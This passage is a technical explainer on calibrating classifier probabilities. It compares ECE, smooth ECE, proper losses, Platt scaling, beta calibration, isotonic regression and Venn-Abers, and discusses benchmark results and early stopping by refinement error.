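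The split comes from weather forecasting. Frederick Sanders introduced it for the Brier score in 1963, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split refinement error further into the uncertainty of the outcome minus the sharpness of the forecast. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate, here 0.415 × 0.585 = 0.243. Sharpness measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate, here 0.076, so refinement error is again 0.243 − 0.076 = 0.167. In 2009 Jochen Bröcker extended both decompositions to proper losses in general.

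In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues gave the two parts a more practical meaning. Let g be any relabelling, that is, any rule that replaces each output of the model f with a new one and uses no other information. They prove that

refinement error = min over g of Risk(g ∘ f)
calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g ∘ f)

where Risk is the expected loss. So refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling can reach, and calibration error is the excess over it. The proof rests on the definition of a proper loss. A relabelling has to pick one number for all the examples that share an output, and the number with the lowest expected loss is the frequency of positives among them. Once every output equals its frequency, the calibration term is 0 and only refinement error remains.

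The result also gives a way to estimate calibration and refinement error when outputs don't fall into groups. In most datasets nearly every example has its own logit, so the best relabelling would assign each example its own outcome and reach a loss of zero by overfitting. Berta and colleagues therefore search only a small family of relabellings, such as temperature scaling. The loss after the fit estimates refinement error, which they use to decide when to stop training, and the drop in loss estimates calibration error. If the family doesn't contain the right correction, some calibration error is counted as refinement error. On the 1,000 examples, a fitted temperature can't shift the probabilities down, so it leaves 0.008 of the Brier score's 0.023 calibration error in place.

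### Why no relabelling can lower refinement error

Applying a relabelling g to a classifier's outputs can't lower its refinement error. Applying g and then a further relabelling h is itself a relabelling of the original outputs, so even with the best h, the combination can't do better than the best way of relabelling them directly.

If g is one-to-one, applying it can't raise refinement error either. Different outputs stay different, so one can undo g and then apply the best relabelling of the original outputs. A sigmoid with a positive slope is one-to-one, so Platt scaling can remove calibration error without raising refinement error.

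Refinement error rises when relabelling assigns the same probability to outputs with different observed frequencies. For example, if the groups at logits of 2 and 4 were both assigned their combined frequency of 0.72, the refinement error of the whole dataset would rise from 0.167 to 0.171. If the other groups were assigned their own observed frequencies, the new forecast would be perfectly calibrated but slightly less informative.

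Refinement error and AUC both describe discrimination, but they can disagree. A sigmoid with a negative slope is also one-to-one, so it leaves refinement error at 0.167, but it reverses the ranking and lowers AUC from 0.818 to 0.182. Refinement error measures how much information the outputs carry about the label, and a reversed ranking carries as much as the original if someone knows it is reversed.

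Berta and colleagues analyse a case that separates calibration error from refinement error: a linear classifier with two equally common classes, whose inputs follow bell curves of the same shape centred on opposite sides of zero. Here, the classifier's confidence is the standard deviation of its logits within a class, and its expertise is the distance between the two classes' average logits, measured in those standard deviations. Refinement error and the error rate depend only on expertise. Calibration error is zero exactly when confidence equals expertise.

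In the earlier example, with average logits of 1 and −1 and a variance of 2, confidence and expertise are both 1.41. Doubling every logit raises confidence to 2.83 but leaves expertise at 1.41 and the error rate at 24%. Multiplying the doubled logits by a slope of 0.5 makes confidence and expertise equal again. If the classes are unbalanced or their average logits are not centred on zero, the correction also needs an intercept.

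Relabelling cannot remove some errors. Suppose that half of the 200 examples at a logit of 2 have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.34. The calibrated probability for the group is the average, 0.62, which is off by 0.28 for every example. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach call this part of refinement error the grouping loss. Here it makes up 0.078 of the group's refinement error of 0.236, and only a classifier that tells the two kinds of example apart could remove it.

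### Bins and noise

ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Gaps with opposite signs cancel within a bin, so merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. After the intercept-only fit, ECE is 0.110 with ten bins and 0 with one bin.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) gives an extreme example with only two outputs. Suppose half of all examples are positive, and a model outputs 0.501 for every positive and 0.499 for every negative. If 0.5 is the boundary between two bins, each bin has a gap of 0.499, so ECE is 0.499. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. Even without bins, the exact calibration error jumps from 0.499 to 0 if the model instead outputs 0.5 for every example.

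The Brier score rises only from 0.249 to 0.25 when the outputs become equal. While the outputs differ, they identify every positive, so refinement error is 0 and the whole loss is calibration error. Once they are equal, they no longer distinguish positives from negatives, and the whole loss is refinement error.

Small samples push ECE upwards. Even if a bin's predictions are exactly right, the observed frequency will differ from them by chance, and ECE uses absolute values, so these gaps don't cancel between bins. For a bin with n examples and a true frequency of f, the expected gap is about 0.8√(f(1 − f)/n). If we drew 1,000 new examples from the same five groups and predicted their exact probabilities, we should still expect an ECE of about 0.023, or about 0.07 with 100 examples.

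The calibration error of 0.002 after Platt scaling was measured on the same examples used to fit the slope and intercept, so new examples are unlikely to give an error this low. But the error before scaling, 0.132, is far above the noise, so the improvement is real.

Using more bins makes the measured calibration error noisier because each bin holds fewer examples. Ten times as many bins makes the noise roughly three times as large. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more of the real error.

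The worst bin is noisier still. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on 1,000 artificial examples with ten features each. The label was positive whenever the first two features added up to more than 1, and the other eight were irrelevant. These are averages over 50 runs, where the worst-bin error is the largest gap in any single bin:

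| Measure | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Worst-bin error | 0.358 | 0.456 | 0.476 |
| Brier score | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Log loss | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.113 |

Both methods improved ECE and both losses but widened the gap in the worst bin. Nearly empty bins are probably the main reason, although Sinaga and Nair suggest greater confidence in correct predictions. The features fully determine the label here, so the correct probability is always 0 or 1, and better forecasts leave few examples in the middle bins. A bin that holds only one example, a positive predicted at 0.5, has a gap of 0.5 however good the other predictions are. The standard deviation of the worst bin's gap across runs also rose from 0.05 to 0.11 or 0.12 after calibration, as one would expect from bins with few examples.

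### The constant forecast

The constant forecast described earlier is calibrated without using any information about the example, and better bins and more data don't fix that. Here it is with three other forecasts for the 1,000 examples. The third replaces every output with its observed frequency, except that it assigns 0.72 to both of the top two groups.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
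|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network | 0.132 | 0.190 | 0.625 | 0.818 |
| Platt scaling | 0.002 | 0.167 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| Top two groups merged | 0 | 0.171 | 0.518 | 0.802 |
| Always 0.415 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.679 | 0.500 |

On ECE, the constant forecast ties for first place. On every other measure it comes last, behind even the uncorrected network.

This happens in real comparisons too. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on binary tasks with tabular data, including a baseline that always predicts the share of positives in its training data. They measured calibration with an index that resembles ECE but divides each bin's gap by the largest gap possible at that average prediction. The baseline came first on this index, with an average rank of 3.16, but only three of the other classifiers tended to do worse than it on log loss.

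In a multiclass problem the trick is harder to spot, because one can replace the confidence with a constant and still name the same top class. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did this to a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then gave that figure as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 others, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 999 classes. They compared this with three serious methods, one of which, histogram binning, replaces each output with the observed frequency in its bin:

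| Method | Accuracy | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, bins of equal count | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.57 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.120 | infinite |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.081 | infinite |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.45 |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would choose the constant. Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers reported little else, at least in their main text. One is the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues that drew attention to overconfident networks. Chidambaram and Ge don't dispute these papers' findings, many of which others have since confirmed, but they urge researchers to also report a proper loss.

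The log loss of 1.45 somewhat overstates the harm done by the constant itself. Whenever the top class is wrong, the true class has a probability of only 0.15/999, which gives a log loss of 8.8, and these cases account for nine tenths of the total. Most of the damage therefore comes from giving the other 999 classes equal probabilities. This cannot happen with a single yes-or-no label, and in the earlier table the constant raised log loss only from 0.625 to 0.679.

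The choice of bins also mattered on ImageNet. Histogram binning nearly halved ECE with equal-width bins but raised it with bins that each held the same number of predictions.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the bins altogether. Each example has a residual y − p, the outcome minus the prediction. Instead of sorting residuals into bins, they spread each one over nearby probabilities with a bell curve K, add up the results at every point t, and only then take absolute values:

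smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

where t runs from 0 to 1. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, the part of the curve that would extend past 0 or 1 is reflected back inside, which reduces bias at the edges.

The width of the curve plays the role of bin size. A wide curve lets distant errors cancel, and a narrow one picks up noise. Błasiok and Nakkiran set the width automatically, using a simple search to find the value that equals the resulting smooth ECE. The measurement is therefore coarser for models with larger errors.

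For the model that outputs 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE is about 0.02, and it shrinks steadily to 0 as the two outputs approach each other. This makes sense if the aim is to measure a model's distance from calibration, since moving both outputs by 0.001, to 0.5, would calibrate this one. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE closely tracks that distance for any model.

A statistic by David Spiegelhalter, which Manokhin and Grønhaug also report, needs neither bins nor smoothing:

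Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If the model is calibrated, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 or below about −2 suggest miscalibration. On the 1,000 examples, Z falls from 16.4 to −0.1. Unlike ECE, Z accounts for sampling noise. But the factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so the gap of 0.12 in the middle group adds nothing to Z.

The constant forecast also scores well on both measures. Always predicting 0.415 on the 1,000 examples gives a Z of exactly 0, and Chidambaram and Ge's constant confidence on ImageNet had a smooth ECE of 0.002, the same as its ordinary ECE.

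*How Flawed Is ECE?* compares ordinary ECE with a version that smooths the logits, using trained image models on CIFAR and ImageNet, and finds that the two give similar values. The sudden jumps in ECE occur when outputs cluster on either side of a bin's edge, and trained networks usually spread their outputs out. Smoothing would therefore probably change few published conclusions about such models. This defends ordinary ECE only against the objection about jumps, and the constant forecast remains just as much of a problem.

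### Measuring the drop in loss

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing calibration methods by how much each one lowers a proper loss on the same test examples. Remapping a model's outputs cannot lower refinement error, so any drop in the loss must come from lower calibration error, apart from sampling noise. A method that discards information raises refinement error, which makes the drop smaller.

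On the 1,000 examples, Platt scaling lowers the Brier score by 0.023, the forecast that merges the top two groups lowers it by 0.019, and the constant forecast raises it by 0.052. Their order by ECE is the reverse, apart from the tie. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, methods based on bins also rank well on ECE but often make the Brier score worse.

The Brier score is the main measure because a single confident mistake can make log loss infinite. However, the Brier score is less sensitive to miscalibration on rare labels. If a label is true 1% of the time and a model always predicts 3%, calibration error makes up 14% of its log loss but only 4% of its Brier score. Overestimating the probability of a rare disease threefold would barely change a Brier score averaged over many labels.

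The drop in loss is a good way to choose between calibration methods for one classifier, and Berta and colleagues claim only that. It is much less useful for comparing classifiers, because a network that starts out badly calibrated has more to gain. It also doesn't measure how far off the remaining probabilities are. An ECE of 0.132 means that predictions miss by 13 percentage points on average, which a doctor can interpret, but a drop of 0.023 in Brier score can't be read this way. So ECE is still worth reporting next to a proper loss, along with the bins and the number of test examples used to compute it.

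## How does Platt scaling compare with other methods, and where does it fail?

Calibration methods differ mainly in the curves they can fit. Platt scaling on logits fits a straight line relating the logit to the log-odds of the observed frequency. Temperature scaling requires that line to pass through the origin, so it can't correct probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Other methods let the line curve, or fit a shape that has no fixed formula.

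Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2017, allows one kind of bend. If p is the network's probability, the new probability is

σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c)

When a = b, the two logarithms combine into a·log(p/(1 − p)), and the formula becomes Platt scaling on logits. The derivation is similar to the one with two bell curves, but it assumes that the network's outputs follow one beta distribution among the positives and another among the negatives. The ratio of the two densities is then a power of p times a power of 1 − p, and its logarithm is the expression inside the sigmoid.

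The derivative of that expression with respect to the logit is a(1 − p) + bp. This slope is close to a when p is near 0 and close to b when p is near 1, so beta calibration can correct low and high scores by different amounts. Neither a nor b may be negative, which prevents the curve from reversing the ranking.

Take a second network with the same five logits as before, all equally common. It is nearly right about its low scores and overconfident about its high ones. These are the best fits for temperature scaling and Platt scaling with unlimited data, next to a beta curve with a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0:

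| Logit | Observed frequency | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.110 | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.305 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.881 | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.730 | 0.982 | 0.868 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| ECE | | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to low and high scores, so correcting the high scores makes the low ones worse, and ECE barely changes. Platt scaling removes about two thirds of the error. The rest remains because Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds, and the true relationship is curved.

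Quadratic scaling adds a multiple of z² to the linear function of the score z inside Platt scaling's sigmoid. This suits bell-shaped scores whose variances differ between the two classes, but it can reverse the ranking of examples with scores beyond the resulting parabola's turning point.

### Curves without a formula

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration examples by score and uses each example's label, 0 or 1, as its first estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one for the next-higher score, the method merges the two and gives the merged examples their average label. It repeats this until the estimates never fall as the score rises. It would reproduce the second network's frequencies exactly, because they already rise with the score.

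That freedom causes two problems. The steps create ties, and the outermost steps often assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the lowest-scoring calibration examples are all negative, any new example that scores as low gets a probability of 0. If that example is positive, its log loss is infinite.

Isotonic regression can give a new example a probability of exactly 0. Venn-Abers calibration avoids this by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new example, first with the example added to the calibration set as a negative, which gives it a probability p₀, and then with it added as a positive, which gives p₁. The two are usually combined as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose the calibration set has ten negatives that all score below ten positives, and a new example scores below all twenty. Then p₀ is 0, and p₁ is 1/11 because the new example, labeled positive, is pooled with the ten negatives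 above it. The combined probability is 1/12, or about 0.083, whereas ordinary isotonic regression gives 0. Platt's softened target for negatives is also 1/12 when the calibration set has ten of them.

Two other methods smooth out the steps. Centered isotonic regression places each step's value at the average score of its examples and joins these points with straight lines, which removes most of the ties. Spline calibration fits a smooth piecewise cubic curve and adds a penalty for curvature, ∫ S″(x)² dx, to the loss. A heavier penalty makes the curve straighter, so it follows the data less closely.

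### Several classes at once

Vector scaling extends the idea to a softmax by giving each class its own slope and intercept, then applying the softmax to the corrected values. With two classes, whose log-probabilities are log p and log(1 − p), the result is σ(a₁ log p − a₂ log(1 − p) + b₁ − b₂). This is beta calibration without the limits on the signs of the slopes. Matrix scaling also lets each class's log-probability affect the corrected values of the other classes.

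### The 2005 advice

Much of the usual advice on choosing between Platt scaling and isotonic regression goes back to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who compared ten kinds of classifier on eight binary tasks in 2005. Boosted trees and SVMs pushed their predictions away from 0 and 1, which gave their reliability diagrams an S shape, and Platt scaling corrected this well. Naive Bayes, which treats its inputs as independent, pushed predictions towards 0 and 1. Its diagram had the opposite shape, and isotonic regression worked better.

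The advice to use Platt scaling for S-shaped distortions is based on fitting the sigmoid to predictions between 0 and 1. Correcting an overconfident classifier requires a curve that is steepest at both ends, and a rising sigmoid on that scale never has this shape. On logits, a slope above 1 gives an S-shaped reliability curve and a slope below 1 gives the opposite shape, so Platt scaling can correct either distortion. Symmetric overconfidence, which is typical of the networks Guo and colleagues studied, is therefore not a reason to avoid Platt scaling on logits.

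Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also varied the size of the calibration set. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 examples, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was as good or better. The 1,000-example threshold, still quoted as a rule of thumb, is a poor guide for rare labels. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 examples include only about ten positives, so isotonic regression has very little data for placing its steps.

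### Nearly two thousand experiments

A much larger comparison is CalArena, the benchmark that scores methods by the drop in a proper loss. It covers 1,791 combinations of a trained model and a dataset. For binary tasks, Berta and colleagues used three groups: 832 experiments with classical models on tabular data, 314 with newer tabular models, and 13 with image models. Every method received the model's probabilities, which "Platt on logits" converts back to logits first. The average drops in Brier score, in thousandths, were:

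| Method | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 3.6 | 2.5 | 32.1 |
| Spline | 3.5 | 2.2 | 28.5 |
| Beta calibration | 3.4 | 2.5 | 31.7 |
| Platt on logits | 3.0 | 2.5 | 33.9 |
| Venn-Abers | 2.8 | 1.6 | 34.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.4 | 1.4 | 28.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.3 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Platt on probabilities | 1.6 | 0.5 | 10.8 |

The choice of input mattered more than the choice between Platt scaling and beta calibration. Applying Platt scaling to logits instead of probabilities increased the drop by 1.4 to 23.1 thousandths. Switching from Platt scaling on logits to beta calibration increased the drop by another 0.4 thousandths for the classical models, made no difference for the newer tabular models, and reduced it by 2.2 thousandths for the vision models. The intercept also helped, since Platt scaling on logits did better than temperature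 scaling in all three groups.

The gains on tabular data are small, and their 95% intervals include zero. Averages like these can also depend on a few badly calibrated models. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by win rate, the share of competitors, including the uncorrected model, that a method beats in an experiment. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration had the highest win rates when averaged over the three groups.

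Platt scaling owes its place in the average ranking largely to vision. It came first there, with a win rate above 0.8, compared with less than 0.2 for the uncorrected models. In both tabular groups, the top three methods were splines, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. The average gives each group equal weight, so 13 vision experiments count as much as 832 tabular ones. Those 13 come from only three datasets: breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, and CIFAR-10 with its ten classes regrouped into animals and machines. The vision result is encouraging for using Platt scaling on neural networks, but a few more datasets could easily change the order at the top.

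For classical tabular models, Platt scaling applied to probabilities had a lower win rate than no correction, even though it lowered the average Brier score by 0.0016. It probably helped a few badly calibrated models a lot and made many well-calibrated ones slightly worse, as one would expect from a curve that can't leave correct probabilities unchanged.

Isotonic regression did far worse on log loss than on the Brier score. It raised the classical models' average log loss by 0.16, while Venn-Abers lowered it by 0.016. The likely cause is that isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Centered isotonic regression can also output them, and it raised log loss by the same amount.

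The benchmark also provides some support for keeping the order of the scores. Berta and colleagues tried CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, as a calibrator. It improved when they forced its output to rise with the original probability, and improved further when they also kept the trees shallow. Requiring the curve to increase rules out many patterns that are more likely to be noise than real features of the classifier.

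### Few classes and many

For multiclass tasks, Berta and colleagues tested one-versus-rest Platt scaling against methods that correct all the classes together. These are the average drops in Brier score, again in thousandths:

| Method | Classical tabular (520) | Vision (20) | ImageNet (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized matrix scaling | 6.3 | 51.7 | too slow |
| Vector scaling | 5.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
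| Separate Platt sigmoids | 5.0 | 45.2 | 1.1 |
| Separate isotonic fits | 4.5 | 41.6 | −14.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.1 | 40.9 | 3.2 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.4 | −101.2 | too slow |

Separate sigmoids did as well as vector scaling on the tabular tasks but worse on the vision tasks, which include datasets with 100 and 200 classes. On the vision tasks, they still lowered the Brier score more than temperature scaling did. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they did worse than temperature scaling too, and accuracy dropped by 0.23 percentage points. Fitting a separate sigmoid to each of the 1,000 classes takes 2,000 parameters, which can overfit, unlike temperature scaling's single parameter.

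The ImageNet result is only partly relevant to a multi-label network, which has the same shortage of positives but does not divide by the sum. Separate sigmoids also ran about a hundred times faster than separate splines in this benchmark, which is useful when there are many labels.

### A less favourable result

Manokhin and Grønhaug found Platt scaling much less reliable. They applied five calibration methods to their 21 classifiers on 30 binary datasets, with five splits of each. Platt scaling lowered log loss in 49.8% of cases, beta calibration in 67.1% and Venn-Abers in 63.2%. The average changes in log loss were −9.75%, −13.7% and −14.17%, respectively. Platt scaling can reduce log loss by almost a tenth on average while helping in only half the cases if the reductions are much larger than the increases.

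The 30 datasets come from the same collection that CalArena uses for its newer tabular models, where Platt on logits and beta calibration lowered the Brier score equally. The difference might come from the sigmoid's input. Manokhin and Grønhaug define a calibrator as a function from probabilities to probabilities, which suggests that the sigmoid received probabilities, but they also describe Platt scaling as a fit to "raw scores".

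The results are more consistent with a sigmoid fitted to probabilities than to logits. Beta calibration has only one more parameter than Platt scaling on logits, so the two should usually perform alike. On the newer tabular models in CalArena, beta calibration lowered log loss by 0.0143, Platt scaling on logits by 0.0139 and Platt scaling on probabilities by 0.0074. A wide gap between Platt scaling and beta calibration therefore suggests that the sigmoid received probabilities, though the choice of classifiers may also contribute. Even on logits, Platt scaling had a lower win rate than beta calibration on these models.

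The calibrated classifiers also had less training data. The uncalibrated ones trained on four fifths of each dataset, while the calibrated ones trained on only part of that because the rest was used to fit the calibration curve. Calibration may therefore have raised log loss in some cases because the classifier itself was worse. This would lower every method's success rate, but it can't explain why Platt scaling did worse than beta calibration, since both methods needed data to fit the curve. CalArena avoids this problem by using the same classifier before and after calibration.

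The loss of training data probably also explains most of the changes in ranking, which an increasing sigmoid can't cause. Average AUC rose by 0.062% with beta calibration and fell by less than one percent with each of the other methods. The study has no significance tests, and the changes may be mostly noise.

Strong classifiers gained the least from calibration. It seldom lowered log loss for CatBoost, the explainable boosting machine or TabICL, a pretrained network for tabular data, but usually did for linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler method. A classifier that is already close to calibrated has little to gain from a calibration curve, and may lose more by giving up training data to fit one.

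### More data can't fix the wrong shape

Platt scaling finds the best-fitting sigmoid, but the resulting probabilities may still be miscalibrated. For the second network above, the ECE after Platt scaling would remain 0.043 even with unlimited data, because more examples only make the estimates of the slope and intercept more precise.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give another counterexample in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* Their classifier outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and the sigmoid takes these probabilities directly. The sigmoid has only two parameters, so it can't match every set of four outcome frequencies, and they choose a set it misses. Even the sigmoid with the lowest possible expected log loss remains some distance from calibration. The problem also occurs with logits, which the second network's sigmoid took as input.

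To say what a method can guarantee, they introduce the cutoff calibration error. Take any interval I of predicted probabilities and measure

|E[(Y − p) · 1{p ∈ I}]|

where 1{p ∈ I} is 1 if the prediction lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. The error is the largest value that any interval gives. After Platt scaling, the second network's worst interval contains the groups at logits of 0 and 2. These make up 40% of the examples, and their predictions are 5.4 percentage points too low on average, so the cutoff error is 0.4 × 0.054, or 0.022.

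Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression brings this error towards zero whatever the data look like. With n calibration examples, it is at most

(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, this works out at 35.4/√n. The error can never exceed 1, so the bound tells us nothing until there are about 1,260 examples, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about half a million. The real error is usually much smaller. The theorem shows that isotonic regression eventually gets there, but doesn't show that it beats Platt scaling on a calibration set of ordinary size.

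They also propose a version of Platt scaling with the same kind of guarantee. It fits the usual sigmoid, measures its cutoff error on the calibration set, and keeps the sigmoid if the error is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise it uses the constant forecast, which erases the ranking.

The suggested tolerance is about 22.4/√n, where n is the size of the calibration set. For the second network, the tolerance stays above 0.022 until the set has about a million examples, so the algorithm would normally accept the flawed sigmoid on smaller sets. On much larger sets, it would replace a useful forecast with a prediction of 0.367 for every case. Falling back on isotonic regression instead would preserve most of the ranking and still provide a guarantee.

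Guaranteeing a low ECE for every possible distribution conflicts with preserving the full ranking. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any procedure with this guarantee must usually return a function with at most about n² distinct outputs. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration can't have the guarantee because they map different scores to different probabilities, which gives infinitely many outputs when the scores are continuous. They can still be well calibrated on a particular dataset if the curve has the right shape.

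### Trees with class weights

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested calibration on a smaller practical problem: predicting which of a telephone company's customers will leave. The dataset has 7,043 customers, of whom 27% left. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, trained with extra weight on the customers who left. The calibration set had about 1,100 customers and the test set 1,409. These are the average values of ECE over 15 random splits:

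| Classifier | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Extra trees | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.086 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.113 |
| CatBoost | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.116 |

In Roy's comparison, isotonic regression was best for four of the five classifiers. Platt scaling removed about two thirds of the error from the two worst-calibrated classifiers but made the two best-calibrated ones worse. Roy doesn't specify the sigmoid's input, but fitting it on probabilities typically harms classifiers that are already well calibrated, so fitting it on logits might have worked better here.

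Temperature scaling failed on the classifiers that most needed correcting. Roy attributes this to class weighting, which pushes the predictions into two clusters near 0 and 1 that a single temperature can't correct. A simpler explanation is that temperature scaling has no intercept. Customers who stayed outnumbered those who left by 2.77 to 1, so balancing the classes adds as much as log 2.77, or about 1, to every logit. Platt scaling has an intercept that can undo this shift, and it removed most of the error with a curve that is otherwise as simple as temperature scaling's.

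The comparison somewhat overstates isotonic regression's lead. With 15 bins and 1,409 customers, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of nearly 0.03, so isotonic regression had little left to correct. Binned measures also tend to favour methods that produce step functions. In all three of CalArena's binary groups, for example, isotonic regression improved ECE more than Platt scaling on logits, but did worse on the Brier score. The calibration test covers only one dataset, which is not enough to justify making isotonic regression the default for weighted trees.

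### Choosing a method

The shape of the curve is easiest to see on the log-odds scale. One can sort the calibration examples into perhaps ten groups by logit and plot the log-odds of each group's observed frequency against its average logit. If the points lie close to a straight line, Platt scaling on logits is enough. If the curve is steeper at one end than the other, beta calibration can fit it. If it has several bends or a long flat stretch, it needs a spline or isotonic regression.

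The larger the bend, the fewer calibration examples are needed to justify an extra parameter to fit it. With n examples, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss through overfitting. In the second network, Platt scaling's wrong shape adds 0.0075 to the loss however large n is, so the third parameter of beta calibration reduces the expected loss overall from about 70 examples. A bend a tenth as large would add about a hundredth as much loss, and the extra parameter would need almost 7,000 examples to help. These figures assume enough examples of both classes for the approximation to hold, but if the label is rare, 70 examples would include too few positives.

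Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it estimates a whole curve. With ten times as many examples, the typical squared error of a correctly specified sigmoid falls by a factor of 10, but that of isotonic regression falls by a factor of only about 4.6. With a few hundred examples, isotonic regression is often less accurate than a sigmoid whose shape is slightly wrong. With many thousands, including at least several hundred positives, it is worth considering if tied probabilities do no harm. Venn-Abers is a safer version when log loss matters because it avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

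Platt scaling on logits is a sensible first choice for most labels of a neural network. Beta calibration is worth trying once a label has a few hundred positive examples. For labels with only a handful of positives, the shared or penalized sigmoids described earlier work better.

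## Does training for better ranking cost better probabilities?

Fitting a sigmoid with a positive slope after training preserves the ranking within each label. During training, good ranking and good probabilities need not conflict in principle, because the true probabilities are calibrated and also give the best possible ranking. In practice they may conflict, because a network learns from limited data, training has to stop at some point, and some losses depend only on the order of the scores.

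### How confidence outruns accuracy

Suppose a network classifies all its training examples correctly, with a logit of 3 for every positive and −3 for every negative. Its training log loss is 0.049. Doubling the last layer's weights would double every logit and cut the loss to 0.002 without changing any yes-or-no predictions. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits away from zero long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data.

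On new examples the logits are just as large, but some have the wrong sign. Say that 5% do at first, and that the network later learns a little more, so that only 4% do:

| | Earlier epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the logits | 3 | 6 |
| Confidence | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy on new examples | 95% | 96% |
| Training log loss | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Validation log loss | 0.199 | 0.242 |
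| Validation log loss after temperature scaling | 0.199 | 0.168 |

The later network separates the classes better, and dividing its logits by 1.9 would give it better probabilities too. But anyone who keeps the epoch with the lowest validation loss will choose the earlier network.

### Stopping on the loss after calibration

Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different epochs in real networks too, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise that minimizes neither. Their method, "refine, then calibrate", fits a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and keeps the epoch with the lowest loss after that fit. This loss estimates refinement error, and calibration error can be dealt with after training.

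They tested the rule on two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each network trained for 300 epochs, ten times per dataset, with a tenth of the training data held back for validation. Every network got a fitted temperature at the end, so any difference comes from the choice of epoch:

| Network and dataset | Log loss, stopping on raw loss | Log loss, stopping on scaled loss | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, scaled |
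|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gains in log loss were modest, from zero to about 4%. Only the gains on CIFAR-100, about 3%, were clearly larger than the variation between runs. Stopping on the Brier score, which needs no temperature, did about as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but did not improve log loss on CIFAR-100. Stopping on accuracy gave the worst log loss on SVHN.

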